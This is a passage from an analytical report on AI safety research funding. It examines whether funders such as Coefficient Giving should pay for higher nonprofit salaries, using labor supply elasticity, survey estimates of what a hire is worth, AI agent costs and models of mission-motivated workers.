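Mendel argued that more grantmakers would put more money to good use. The team estimated that its own grants did about as much good per dollar after it tripled in size as before. If so, it was not running out of good projects to fund in 2024. But the team was recruiting when Mendel wrote this, and most of the grants were too recent for anyone to know their results.

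Creating a new organization takes months of a grant investigator's time, while adding $500,000 to a grant renewal for staff raises takes very little. A funder with plenty of money and few staff might therefore approve raises even when a new project would do more good.

### When one funder pays for most of the field

The funders listed in *AI safety funder bulletin* gave about $550 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving gave $400 million, a little over 70 percent of the total. If the bulletin's forecasts for 2026 are right, Coefficient Giving will more than double its spending, but its share will fall to about 56 percent. These figures are rough because some are guesses and some money is counted twice when one funder gives to another.

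Coefficient Giving's influence may extend beyond its own share of funding. Across all its causes, it directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025. It has also funded other grantmakers. Bergal and colleagues reported that Open Philanthropy supplied about 45 percent of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022, although the fund was trying to become more independent.

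If a funder this large refused to support salaries above a certain level, that level could become a ceiling for the field. Suppose Coefficient Giving would fund researchers only up to $300,000 each, and a nonprofit wanted to pay ten of them $400,000 each. The nonprofit would need another $1 million a year from someone else. One or two nonprofits could probably raise that much. But 30 nonprofits in this position would need about $30 million a year, as much as the Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to give to the whole field in 2026.

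The opposite can happen when the main funder encourages raises. Its favored grantees pay more, and other nonprofits must follow or lose staff, so the new salaries become a floor. This seems more likely now, given what Coefficient Giving has told its grantees. Coefficient Giving has not published any amounts, so a nonprofit preparing a budget may treat the salary ranges that Redwood and METR advertise as a guide to what funders will accept. Nonprofits that rely on smaller donors compete for the same staff with less money.

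A published salary scale would let every applicant know what to expect, but it would probably become the standard for the whole field, including jobs it did not suit. In the annual letter, Berger warned against a related mistake, which is for Coefficient Giving to behave as if it had all the answers and treat grantees almost like subcontractors. Nonprofits often know more than the funder about which of their staff might leave and why, so it makes sense for a funder to ask for that evidence before proposing salaries.

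### Where the extra staff come from

A nonprofit that raises pay may attract people from other organizations its funder supports. Suppose a FAR.AI researcher earning $190,000 moves to Redwood for $350,000. Coefficient Giving funds both employers, so it may end up paying $160,000 more for the same person's work. The field benefits only if the researcher is more useful at Redwood. FAR.AI also has to find a replacement, and may have to raise salaries to do so.

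Governments and universities can lose people in the same way. If METR hired someone from the UK AI Security Institute, which pays much less, the British government would have one fewer person able to assess AI systems. Higher nonprofit salaries would also make it harder for regulators to hire experts whose training philanthropists funded.

Suppose a nonprofit raises its salaries and hires four researchers. Two come from other safety nonprofits, one from a government institute and one from a lab team that builds commercial products. Only the lab hire is new to AI safety. The field gains more if the other employers find replacements from outside it. It would gain nothing if the lab hire had instead been doing equally useful safety work at the lab. The cost per researcher gained also depends on any raises that existing staff receive.

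*Jobs at EA-organizations are overpaid, here is why*, a forum post about effective altruism, argues that organizations in the movement waste money by competing for staff. A role's value to the world is the good it does minus its cost. But each organization gains by outbidding the others for the best people, even when those people would have worked somewhere in the movement anyway. Salaries rise across the movement, and the organizations together get little more work than they would have at the old salaries.

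This argument is strongest when candidates are choosing among similar nonprofits. It is weaker when they are choosing between a nonprofit and a lab, because a raise may attract someone who would otherwise choose the lab. Coefficient Giving hopes some people will leave frontier labs, because it believes many who work there could do more good by starting their own projects. Its *Project Tailwind* rewards anyone who refers a successful founder.

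A funder that supports most of the field has reason to watch for bidding wars between grantees, since it pays for both sides. It could look at how many of a grantee's recent hires came from other grantees, and give more weight to requests from nonprofits that recruit from labs or from outside AI. It should be careful about asking nonprofits to agree on salaries or not to hire each other's staff, because such agreements can break antitrust law.

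### Do funders take staff from their grantees?

Funders are employers too, and some people in the nonprofit world complain that they pay too much. *Offering higher salaries than social-sector peers* uses GiveWell as its example and suggests that many of its staff would probably earn less in their next-best job, often at another nonprofit. Higher pay could attract people from business, or people whom GiveWell could use better than other nonprofits could. But it could also keep people at GiveWell when they think they could do more good elsewhere.

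A former chief economist of IDinsight, a nonprofit that evaluates development programs, commented that it and another nonprofit, Rethink Priorities, had steadily lost talented people to funders, including GiveWell and Coefficient Giving. Funders usually explained their pay by comparing it with pay at other foundations or in business, which ignores the pay gap between funders and grantees. Nonprofits had less money and feared that high salaries on their tax returns would put donors off. The commenter thought that giving away money was easier and more fun than raising it, so funders shouldn't need to pay more for equally good people.

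Others pointed out that funders offer security as well as money. Someone with children and a mortgage may prefer an employer that will almost certainly exist in ten years. Longer grants would narrow the difference in security between nonprofits and such employers, even if salaries stayed the same.

Sam Anschell, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, shared some of these concerns and replied that Coefficient Giving regularly benchmarks its pay against other foundations and jobs with similar responsibilities. It had also started offering a modest severance payment to staff who leave voluntarily, so they feel freer to go. Several colleagues had left for lower-paid jobs at other nonprofits in the past year, though Anschell couldn't say whether more would have left if Coefficient Giving had paid less.

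Severance helps most with the cost of changing jobs. Someone who moves from a salary of $230,000 to one of $170,000 loses $60,000 every year. Three months' severance at the higher salary would be $57,500, which would cover almost all of the first year's loss but nothing after that.

Benchmarking does not address the complaint if the comparison group is mostly other funders. A GiveWell employee acknowledged in the same discussion that GiveWell's written pay policy does not account for the effect on other organizations.

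Anschell still favored higher pay across the nonprofit world. Anschell believed that raises in animal advocacy had made workplaces more professional and reduced harassment, because employers with more applicants can more easily replace staff who behave badly. Another commenter worried more about capable people who never join a nonprofit because of the pay cut. That argument supports raising salaries at grantees, but not paying more at funders than at grantees.

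The discussion was mostly about global health and other causes. In technical AI safety, some grantees pay much more than their funders. In late 2025, Coefficient Giving advertised $204,000 to $255,000 for a program officer working on safety at AI companies, and $229,000 to $287,000 for a senior one. Both ranges include a $23,000 retirement contribution, which the table leaves out. The OpenAI Foundation offers slightly more for its *Program Officer, AI Model Safety* role.

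| Employer and job | Advertised base salary |
|---|---|
| FAR.AI, research scientist | $120,000–$190,000 |
| Coefficient Giving, program officer | $181,000–$232,000 |
| Coefficient Giving, senior program officer | $206,000–$264,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation, program officer | $220,000–$300,000 |
| METR, research jobs | $285,548–$503,116 |
| Redwood Research, research jobs | $350,000–$850,000 |

A researcher at FAR.AI could earn more by becoming a grantmaker, but one at METR or Redwood would probably have to take a pay cut. Coefficient Giving said it could pay exceptional candidates materially more than its advertised range, and it has since considered raising its pay, so the cut may now be smaller.

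Some of Coefficient Giving's senior staff have moved in the other direction. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, led the funder's technical AI safety program in 2024, according to METR's *Ajeya Cotra*. Joe Carlsmith, who had led a team studying the potential impact of advanced AI, left to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models, according to his *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). Neither move shows that pay was the reason, but the moves and the shortage of grantmakers together suggest that losing researchers to funders is a smaller problem in technical AI safety than in global health.

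To settle the question, the original post suggested that GiveWell and Coefficient Giving publish statistics on where their staff came from, where they went next and what they earned in each job, and ask staff which other jobs they had considered. Coefficient Giving could request the same information from the AI safety nonprofits it funds. Because it funds so many of them, it could then see how often a raise at one grantee had brought in someone from a lab and how often it had only drawn someone away from another grantee.

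## What higher pay costs for each researcher gained

A nonprofit that raises its salaries to attract one more researcher usually has to raise the pay of its current researchers too, so the new hire costs more than their own salary. How much more depends on labor supply elasticity, the percentage increase in the staff an employer can hire and keep when it raises pay by 1 percent.

### The marginal cost of a hire

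Suppose a nonprofit employs n researchers and pays each of them a wage w. One more researcher increases its staff by a fraction 1/n. If the elasticity is e, the nonprofit needs a raise of 1/(ne) to get that increase, which gives each existing researcher an extra w/(ne). Across all n of them, the raises come to w/e. Adding the new person's own wage gives the marginal cost of the hire:

w + w/e = w(1 + 1/e)

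At a labor supply elasticity of 1, an extra researcher costs twice the wage, while at an elasticity of 10, the cost is only 10 percent above the wage. Azar and Marinescu (2024), in *Monopsony Power in the Labor Market*, point out that this result depends on the employer paying everyone the same. Such an employer hires fewer people than it otherwise would, because hiring another person means raising pay for existing employees too.

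The formula holds for small raises. When the raise is large, the new staff also receive the higher wage, so each extra person costs w(1 + r + 1/e), where r is the raise as a fraction of the old wage.

Suppose a nonprofit pays 30 researchers $350,000 each, or $10.5 million a year in total. If it raises everyone's pay by 20 percent, to $420,000, the existing staff cost another $2.1 million a year, even if nobody new joins. The table shows the full cost at three elasticities.

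| Elasticity | Extra researchers | New wage bill | Increase in wage bill | Cost per extra researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | $13.86 million | $3.36 million | $1.12 million |
| 1 | 6 | $15.12 million | $4.62 million | $770,000 |
| 2 | 12 | $17.64 million | $7.14 million | $595,000 |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows which row is closest to the truth for AI safety. The highest elasticity gives the lowest cost per person but requires the largest grant, because the nonprofit has to pay 12 new people.

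The raise is worth funding if an extra researcher's work is worth more than the cost of the raise per researcher gained, plus compute and overhead. If compute and overhead come to $200,000 a year per researcher and the elasticity is 1, the break-even value is $970,000 a year. A funder whose other grants produce $2 of value per dollar should look for at least $1.94 million a year.

### Estimates from other labor markets

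Azar and Marinescu's review of the economics literature finds that the elasticity of labor supply is typically between 2 and 6 for a single employer and between 0.5 and 5 for a whole labor market. It tends to be lower for a market because a market can grow only by attracting people from other kinds of work, while a single employer can also hire from its competitors.

In the simplest model, an employer's labor supply elasticity is the market's elasticity divided by the employer's share of the jobs. Suppose the elasticity for independent AI safety research is 1 and a nonprofit employs a fifth of the researchers, so its own elasticity is 5. At a wage of $350,000, a small raise costs the nonprofit $420,000 per extra researcher. If every nonprofit in the field gives the same raise, the cost is $700,000 per extra researcher, because the nonprofits can no longer gain staff from one another. A funder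 that supports most of the field should use the $700,000 figure, even if each grantee truthfully reports a cost of $420,000.

College professors may be the closest of the groups in the review to AI safety researchers. Goolsbee and Syverson studied four-year nonprofit colleges in the United States, using earlier changes in student applications to identify when a college needed more teachers. Their estimated elasticity fell with seniority, from 7.7 for assistant professors to 3.0 for associate professors and 1.8 for full professors. By the formula above, the marginal cost of a hire is 13 percent above the wage for an assistant professor and 56 percent above it for a full professor. If AI safety is similar, a senior researcher gained by raising pay costs more relative to salary than a junior one, and the salary is also higher.

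These elasticities may be too high because Goolsbee and Syverson estimated how wages respond to employment and then inverted the result. In *Monopsony in Labor Markets*, Sokolova and Sorensen (2021) collected 1,320 estimates from 53 studies and found that inverted estimates tend to be larger than direct estimates of how workers respond to pay.

Mexico's government ran an experiment that directly measured how pay affects recruitment. It offered two salaries for public service jobs and randomly chose which recruitment sites would offer the higher one. A salary 33 percent higher brought in 26 percent more applications and raised the share of job offers that led to a filled post by 35 percent. Together, these changes imply about 70 percent more hires per recruitment drive, and the researchers estimated the elasticity at about 2.15.

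Estimates for other jobs differ widely, at about 0.1 for people doing small paid tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 28.6 for college teachers outside the tenure system. A funder would therefore learn little about AI safety from an average across occupations.

### Evidence from AI safety

No one appears to have published an elasticity estimate for AI safety researchers. The elasticity probably differs between people with and without lab offers. Raising a nonprofit's salary from $350,000 to $420,000 would make little difference to someone with a lab offer of $950,000. It could easily persuade someone whose best alternative is a university job at $250,000, but that person might have accepted $350,000 anyway.

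Some researchers choose a job for reasons other than money. Fortune (2025) tried to interview several AI researchers who had reportedly turned down huge pay packages, but none would talk. Management experts told the magazine that competitive pay still mattered, but culture and good colleagues mattered more than most people imagine. These cases show that a nonprofit can sometimes keep a researcher without matching a lab's pay. They are weaker evidence of how many people would move for a moderate raise, since researchers who receive such offers are rarely short of money.

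METR has said that fundraising limits its recruiting to some degree, which suggests that higher pay would bring it more researchers (an elasticity above zero). METR could estimate the elasticity better by comparing applications, accepted offers and departures before and after its 2026 raise. However, it also rewrote the job description around then, and labs may have changed their own offers, so the raise might not explain all of the difference.

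Nonprofits often have records of declined offers, but these can understate how many candidates they lose over pay, because people who find the advertised pay too low may never apply. A nonprofit could lose many good candidates this way even if almost nobody rejects its offers over pay. Exit interviews are also hard to interpret, because someone who leaves for a lab may gain higher pay, more computing power and a larger team all at once, and may not know which was decisive. Asking what salary would have persuaded them to stay is more useful than asking why they left.

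One nonprofit also makes too few hires for a reliable estimate. If it usually hires ten people a year, chance could easily change that number by three either way. In the worked example, a 20 percent raise at an elasticity of 0.5 adds just three researchers. A funder could learn more by combining records from many grantees, particularly if some raised pay a year before others for reasons unrelated to hiring, such as the date of a grant renewal.

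### What an extra researcher is worth

The other half of the calculation is the value of the researcher's work, which has no market price. Several surveys have asked leaders of effective altruism organizations to estimate that value in dollars.

Early surveys put a very high dollar value on individual hires. In 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017), leaders said how much money would make up for losing a typical recent hire for three years. The median for a junior hire was $250,000, and about a third of the answers were above $500,000. Some leaders wanted more than $10 million for a senior hire. 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018), a survey of 37 people, found that organizations were usually willing to give up several hundred thousand dollars in donations for the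 right junior person and over $1 million for the right senior one. 80,000 Hours warned that many people had answered quickly and instinctively, and that some had understood the questions differently from others.

In those questions, the employee was unavailable to any employer, and the answers did not account for hiring a replacement. Rethink Priorities tried to correct this in 2024 by surveying 25 people at the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting for leaders of effective altruism organizations. It asked them how much money would make up for hiring the second-choice candidate instead of the first, and how much would make up for leaving the job empty.

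| Average value to the organization | Junior hire | Senior hire |
|---|---|---|
| First choice instead of second choice | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| First choice instead of an empty job | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |

Answers to each question typically varied by a factor of 100 or more, so a few very high answers may account for much of these averages. Most respondents worked on building the effective altruism community rather than on technical research, and some found the questions hard to understand.

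Even so, the difference between the two rows matters to a funder. At an elasticity of 1, an extra researcher in the worked example costs $770,000 a year. That is less than the average value of filling a senior job that would otherwise stay empty, but much more than the average value of hiring the first choice instead of the second. A nonprofit with a good second choice therefore has a weak case for a general raise.

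The comparison still makes the raise look better than it is, because respondents named a single payment while the higher wage bill recurs every year. If a senior hire stays for three years, the cost comes to $2.3 million, well above the $1.45 million in the survey. But some respondents may have subtracted the salary they would save by leaving the job unfilled, in which case their answers understate what the work is worth.

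#### How good is the second choice?

80,000 Hours has pointed out that in a large hiring round, how close the second choice is to the first depends on how ability is distributed among the applicants. If 1,000 people apply and their ability follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the best applicant will on average be only about 3 percent better than the next best, so paying much more to secure that person would be a waste.

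Research ability may instead be distributed so that a few people are far better than the rest. Under one common distribution of this type (a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2), there is an even chance that the best applicant is at least 41 percent better than the next best, however many people apply. If the next best applicant's work is worth $1 million a year, a gap of that size is worth more than $400,000 a year. But the nonprofit can gain this only if it can identify the best applicant, which interviews and work tests do not reliably do.

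#### Better researchers instead of more researchers

A nonprofit might keep its staff at 30 and use higher pay to hire better people. The 20 percent raise would then cost $2.1 million a year. If the average researcher's work is worth $1 million a year, the nonprofit breaks even when the team's output rises by 7 percent.

Everyone gets the raise immediately, but the team changes only as people leave. If five of the 30 researchers leave in the first year, their replacements have to be 42 percent better than the people they replace to cover the cost of the raise. After three years and 15 replacements, the required improvement falls to 14 percent.

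Rethink Priorities also found that the median respondent valued a senior hire four to five times as much as a junior one, and suggested that the pay gap was probably smaller. The top of METR's advertised salary range for researchers is about 1.8 times the bottom. Raises for senior researchers could therefore be better value than equal percentage raises for everyone if senior researchers respond to pay, though the estimates for professors suggest that they respond less than junior ones.

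### Keeping existing staff

Higher pay can also persuade researchers to stay. The elasticity already includes this effect, so the extra researchers in the worked example include those who would have left without the raise. The example does not include what a nonprofit saves by not having to replace them.

Suppose again that a researcher produces work worth $1 million a year and earns $350,000, and that the job stays empty for six months after they leave. The nonprofit loses $500,000 of work and saves $175,000 in salary. The replacement then works at half speed for six months, which loses another $250,000 of work. If hiring takes $50,000 of other people's time, the departure costs $625,000 in total.

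In a study of Oregon workers, Bassier, Dube and Naidu found that 10 percent higher pay was associated with about 21 percent fewer departures. If the same were true at the 30-person nonprofit, a 20 percent raise would reduce departures by about 42 percent. If the nonprofit had been losing six people a year, it would now lose three or four and save about $1.6 million a year in replacement costs. That would cover three quarters of the $2.1 million it pays in raises to existing staff. If it had been losing only two, it would save about $500,000. A funder therefore has more reason to support a raise at a nonprofit with high turnover, as long as people are leaving because of pay.

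The loss is larger when a project depends on the person who leaves. If four colleagues can't continue for three months, the nonprofit loses another $1 million of work. It may also lose contacts inside a lab or knowledge that nobody wrote down. But researchers with lab offers may be harder to keep than the Oregon figures suggest, because those figures cover workers of all kinds, most of whom were not choosing between a nonprofit job and one that came with valuable shares.

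### Paying only some people more

Most of the cost of a general raise goes to people who would have stayed anyway. In the worked example at an elasticity of 0.5, the nonprofit spends an extra $3.36 million to gain three researchers. If it could pay those three $420,000 each and leave everyone else at $350,000, it would spend an extra $1.26 million.

A nonprofit can sometimes do part of this by creating a higher salary band for a scarce skill, as METR has done for security specialists. If a 20 percent raise for only a third of the existing staff still attracted six people, the cost per extra researcher would fall from $770,000 to about $537,000. If it attracted only two, in proportion to the smaller group, each would still cost $770,000. The rest of the staff may also object. When 80,000 Hours asked leaders in 2017 how they might spend more on attracting talent, about a third worried that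 paying a new hire more would force them to raise other salaries too.

Another option is to wait until someone resigns, then make a counteroffer. During a wave of resignations, Meta offered most departing senior engineers shares worth about $400,000, vesting over three years, according to *The Pulse*, The Pragmatic Engineer's newsletter for software engineers. The newsletter's writer spoke to seven engineers who had received such offers, and none knew of a more junior engineer who had.

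Making counteroffers only to staff who have outside offers avoids raising pay for people who have no plans to leave, but it encourages staff to look for those offers. One Meta engineer wanted to leave so badly that they accepted a low offer from Google. When Meta countered with shares, the engineer told Google, which raised its offer, and the engineer left anyway. A nonprofit's counteroffer to someone with a lab offer could easily have the same result, since the lab can afford to bid again.

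### Is the problem a shortage of people or of money?

Organizations in the 2018 survey by 80,000 Hours rated themselves 2.8 out of 4 for how much a lack of talent held them back, and 1.5 for a lack of funding. More money could still help, since a nonprofit may be short of people because it pays too little to attract them. 80,000 Hours wrote in a later note that talking generally about "talent constraints" had caused confusion and that it was better to name the particular skills an organization lacked.

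Supporters of higher pay suggest a stricter definition, under which an employer is short of talent only if it can't find the people it needs at competitive pay. They argue that offering more money is the ordinary way to get more of something, including labor. They add that low pay discourages experienced people most. A senior engineer usually has a better-paid alternative than a new graduate does, and is more likely to have children and a mortgage. Low salaries could help explain why nonprofits have plenty of junior applicants and few senior ones.

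Higher pay might also help a nonprofit hire sooner. A nonprofit that believes dangerous AI is a few years away should be willing to pay more to fill a job this month instead of in six months. An unusually high salary also attracts attention from engineers who have never heard of the nonprofit but might agree with its aims. A nonprofit can get these benefits without matching company salaries. An offer of $100,000 might be enough for someone undecided between earning $75,000 at another nonprofit and $150,000 in business.

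Skeptics reply that nonprofits already offer more when they think it will secure a particular person, so further raises would mostly go to people who would join or stay anyway. Suppose ten people earn $100,000 each and do work worth $1 million each. If doubling their pay attracts one more person, the wage bill rises by $1.2 million for $1 million of extra work, and the nonprofit is worse off. Doubling pay to get 10 percent more staff corresponds to an elasticity of 0.1.

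The result changes if a 20 percent raise is enough to attract the extra person. The wage bill then rises by $320,000, and each added dollar produces about $3 of work. The extra work is worth more than the added wages until the raise needed to attract one more person reaches about 80 percent. But the original salaries produced $10 of work per dollar, so a funder who could support another nonprofit like this one would get more work by spending the money there. Salaries are also much easier to raise later than to cut, which is a reason to start with a smaller raise when the elasticity is uncertain.

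The skeptics' reply is convincing for candidates a nonprofit has already met. But the nonprofit can't negotiate with people who saw the salary and never applied, and only a higher advertised range would reach them. An elasticity of 0.1 is also far below most estimates from other labor markets. From a funder's perspective, a nonprofit is short of money if it can't afford available researchers whose work is worth more than their marginal cost. If the elasticity is so low that the marginal cost exceeds the value of the work, the nonprofit is short of talent, and funding a raise won't solve the problem.

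### Other ways to spend the same money

At an elasticity of 1, the 20 percent raise costs $4.62 million a year and brings in six researchers. The table compares some alternatives. The unit costs are invented, except the one for AI agents, which comes from OpenAI's reported spending.

| Use of $4.62 million a year | Cost per unit | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
| General raise at an elasticity of 1 | $770,000 | 6 researchers |
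| Junior researchers | $200,000 | 23 researchers |
| Researchers in cheaper cities | $250,000 | 18 researchers |
| Training places | $60,000 | 77 fellows |
| AI agents | $600,000 per researcher | Agents for 7 or 8 researchers |

#### Junior researchers and cheaper cities

If each senior researcher can supervise three junior researchers, a nonprofit with 23 juniors needs eight senior researchers with time to supervise them. In late 2025, MATS Research, which runs the MATS training program, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders and found that most technical organizations lacked such people. Even with money available, a senior researcher could mentor only a few juniors before the mentoring got worse, so nonprofits preferred people who needed little supervision. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* likewise found that employers mainly wanted people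 who could lead work independently.

One way to avoid this cost is to hire research managers, who support researchers and help keep projects on track. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what organizations have published about hiring, notes that research managers are especially hard to find but need not be great researchers themselves. If a manager paid $300,000 made it possible to supervise three more junior researchers paid $200,000 each, the nonprofit would gain four people for $900,000. At an elasticity of 0.5, gaining a single researcher through a general raise costs more than that.

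Nonprofits can avoid some of the competition with Bay Area labs by hiring in cheaper cities. This may save less than the difference in rents suggests, because they still have to compete with candidates' other offers, some of which may be for remote work at Bay Area salaries. Hiring in cheaper cities is also a poor fit for jobs that involve spending weeks inside a lab.

#### Training programs

More training places would probably not relieve the shortage of senior researchers soon. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete AI safety fellowships in 2026. Many programs accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants, and some leave places empty. The paper concludes that new programs would still be valuable if they trained more senior people or filled specific gaps, such as AI security. It also reports a shortage of experienced heads of operations, whose work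 can let an organization hire several more researchers.

Some critics oppose spending heavily on a few people. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science*, a comment article in *Nature*, cited a package of $250 million over four years that Meta reportedly offered one researcher. In *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad*, they urged universities and mission-driven labs not to compete for stars this way and to support researchers at every level instead. Their argument is strong against copying Meta but weaker against a 20 percent raise at a nonprofit that lacks the senior people its junior researchers need.

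#### AI agents

AI agents now do some of the work that a nonprofit might otherwise hire people for. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed without help about 46 percent of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

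The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of these agents a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. OpenAI's own costs are lower than its list prices, and a nonprofit such as METR can use some models for free. But a nonprofit that paid list prices and matched the median use at OpenAI would spend more per researcher on agents than most researchers earn in salary. The $70,000 raise in the worked example would pay for 29 days of such use.

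AI agents seem to make senior people more valuable relative to junior ones. MATS Research's interviewees said that experienced engineers got far more out of AI tools because they noticed and corrected badly designed code. Junior engineers often accepted poor code that someone later had to rewrite. Organizations expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years, and more people with the judgment to choose research questions and direct AI systems. These are managers' impressions, and it is difficult to measure experimentally how much agents add to a researcher's output.

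Suppose a senior researcher's work is worth $1 million a year without agents and $2 million with $600,000 worth of them. At an elasticity of 0.5, a hire costs $1.12 million, which is more than the work is worth without agents. With agents, the work is worth $1.4 million after subtracting their cost, so the hire is worthwhile. But the nonprofit gains more per dollar by first giving agents to its existing researchers, which produces $1.67 of extra work per dollar, compared with $1.16 for hiring a new researcher and paying for their agents.

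Labs can make the same calculation and may respond by offering senior researchers even more. The wage a nonprofit has to pay would then rise along with the value of the work. Agents are also improving so quickly that a funder should be wary of estimates that assume a researcher will be worth the same in three years. A raise is very hard to reverse, unlike spending on agents, which a nonprofit can change from month to month.

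## Whether lower pay attracts more committed staff

A raise can change how many people work at a nonprofit. It can also change which people apply, accept offers or stay, which is called a selection effect. Some people worry that salaries closer to lab levels would attract people who care more about money than about reducing the risks of AI.

The argument that lower pay attracts more committed staff starts from the fact that commitment is hard to observe. Almost everyone who applies to an AI safety nonprofit says they care about AI safety. But someone who really does care gets something from the job besides money, so they will accept less than an equally able person who doesn't. If the nonprofit offers a salary that only committed people would accept, the others will not apply. The nonprofit ends up with more committed staff and a smaller wage bill.

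Commitment matters most in jobs where nobody can easily check the work. A researcher who chooses their own questions may pick the most interesting ones instead of the most important. An operations manager who hires people like themselves can gradually change the organization's priorities. Commitment matters less for an engineer building a tool, because colleagues will soon see whether the tool works.

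Low pay helps a nonprofit hire the right people only if those who accept it do so because they share its aims. Some may accept it because they enjoy research, want shorter hours or have no better offer. Able people who share the aims must also be willing to take the salary, or the nonprofit will have more committed but less able staff.

Lower pay attracts more committed staff only if savings, debts and family don't strongly affect who accepts it. Suppose two researchers care equally about AI safety, but one has $2 million from selling lab shares and the other has student loans and two children. If the nonprofit pays $150,000, it may get only the wealthier one.

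### When a low salary separates candidates

Let V be the highest yearly pay a candidate could get elsewhere, and m how much of that pay they would give up to work for the nonprofit. The lowest salary they will accept is V − m.

Suppose all candidates are equally able and could earn $400,000 elsewhere. Half are committed enough to accept $250,000 from a nonprofit, and the rest would accept no less than $400,000. A salary of $300,000 would therefore attract only committed candidates. Raising it to $400,000 would also attract the others, making the applicants less committed on average.

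Real candidates also differ in ability, and more able people usually have better offers. Suppose able candidates could earn $600,000 elsewhere and average ones $300,000, and that committed people in both groups would still give up $150,000. The table shows who accepts each salary.

| Candidate | Lowest salary accepted | $200,000 | $350,000 | $500,000 | $650,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, committed | $150,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
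| Average, uncommitted | $300,000 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Able, committed | $450,000 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Able, uncommitted | $600,000 | No | No | No | Yes |

At $350,000, the nonprofit attracts every average candidate, committed or not, but none of the able ones. Raising the salary to $500,000 adds only the able candidates who are committed. If the four groups are the same size, the share of committed people among those willing to take the job rises from a half to two thirds.

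A nonprofit that can recognize ability could then offer $500,000 and hire only people who are both able and committed. At $650,000 it would also attract able people who don't care about the mission, and the salary would no longer screen them out. So the salary that best selects for commitment is somewhat below what able candidates could earn elsewhere, but it may be far above what the nonprofit pays now.

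### Economic models of motivated workers

Economists have argued for decades that nonprofits can gain from paying less. The best-known version of this argument is in Handy and Katz's *The Wage Differential between Nonprofit Institutions and Corporations: Getting More by Paying Less?* (1998). As *The Moral High Ground* (2007) summarizes it, a nonprofit can attract committed managers by combining lower wages with benefits specific to the institution, such as autonomy, flexible work and job security. But the whole package has to be competitive, or able managers will go elsewhere.

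This is an argument for replacing some cash with other benefits rather than just paying less. For example, an AI safety nonprofit could offer its researchers more freedom to publish than a lab does. Such a benefit attracts more committed staff only if committed people value it more than others do. Freedom to choose research questions may not meet this condition, since almost anyone who likes research would want it.

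*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) models a worker whose effort determines how likely a project is to succeed. The worker receives a bonus b for success, and a motivated worker also values success itself by an amount θ. The worker chooses effort equal to b + θ, so motivation can replace part of the bonus. If the worker has a good outside option, the employer has to pay a motivated worker the bonus an unmotivated worker would require, minus θ. With no fixed wage, the motivated worker's bonus is √(2u) − θ, where u is the value of the outside option.

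In an example with money measured in millions of dollars, success is worth $650,000 to the nonprofit, and the worker's outside option is worth $180,000 after subtracting the effort it takes. An unmotivated worker then needs a $600,000 bonus for success, while one who values success at $200,000 will accept $400,000. Both succeed 60 percent of the time, so average pay is $360,000 for the unmotivated worker and $240,000 for the motivated one.

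In this example, the motivated worker accepts lower pay but does not work harder. The model also assumes that the employer can see how motivated each worker is and that all workers are equally able. It therefore explains why a committed researcher might accept less than a lab offers, but it does not show whether a low salary would help a nonprofit find that researcher.

Besley and Ghatak add that people can be committed to different missions. In their model, staff who share their organization's mission work harder for a given bonus than staff who prefer a different one. They warn that such staff can also make the mission harder to change. That could be a problem in AI safety, where a research agenda may become outdated within a year or two.

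DeVaro, Maxwell and Morita (2015) studied how companies and nonprofits compete for a worker who cares about the nonprofit's mission. In their data on California employers, nonprofits paid less than companies, and the gap was larger for more skilled jobs. Nonprofits were also more likely to offer training and benefits, and used less incentive pay. If AI safety follows the same pattern, the senior people nonprofits most need would give up the most pay to work there.

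### How much pay people give up

*Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004) tested whether scientists accept lower pay for jobs that let them take part in science, for example by publishing their work. Comparing salaries across scientists can hide this trade-off, because the best scientists may get offers with both higher pay and more freedom. Stern therefore compared the job offers each biologist had received after a postdoctoral position. Offers that allowed more participation in science paid less, even among jobs outside universities. The result disappeared when Stern did not control for differences between scientists.

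Nonprofits may therefore be able to hire researchers for less than companies pay. But the biologists Stern studied gave up money to do science, not to serve a social mission. A researcher might accept a low salary from an AI safety nonprofit because the problems are interesting, and later drop important problems for more enjoyable ones.

Most nonprofit workers may not be giving up much money. *Is Compassion a Good Career Move?* (2020) used US tax data to follow people who changed employers. The average nonprofit worker earned 5.5 percent less than the average worker at a company. About 80 percent of that gap came from differences between the workers, which leaves a pay cut of about 1 percent for working at a nonprofit. The cut was much larger at traditional charities than at nonprofits that operate more like businesses.

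A low nonprofit salary is weak evidence that someone is making a sacrifice unless the employer knows what else that person could earn. AI safety is unusual because some candidates could earn twice as much elsewhere.

*The Moral High Ground* surveyed 377 executive directors of Canadian nonprofits. They earned an average of $51,400 and expected to earn an average of $22,600 more in a similar job at a company. In the past year, 80 percent had volunteered, compared with 27 percent of Canadians. These directors may well be unusually public-spirited, but the survey did not test whether higher pay would have attracted different people. Only 17 percent of the organizations contacted replied, and fewer than half of those gave the director's pay.

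### Three recruitment experiments

Researchers have randomly varied job advertisements in Mexico, Uganda and Zambia to see how the applicants changed. This is a more direct test than surveying existing staff, which cannot show who would have applied at a different salary.

#### Public jobs in Mexico

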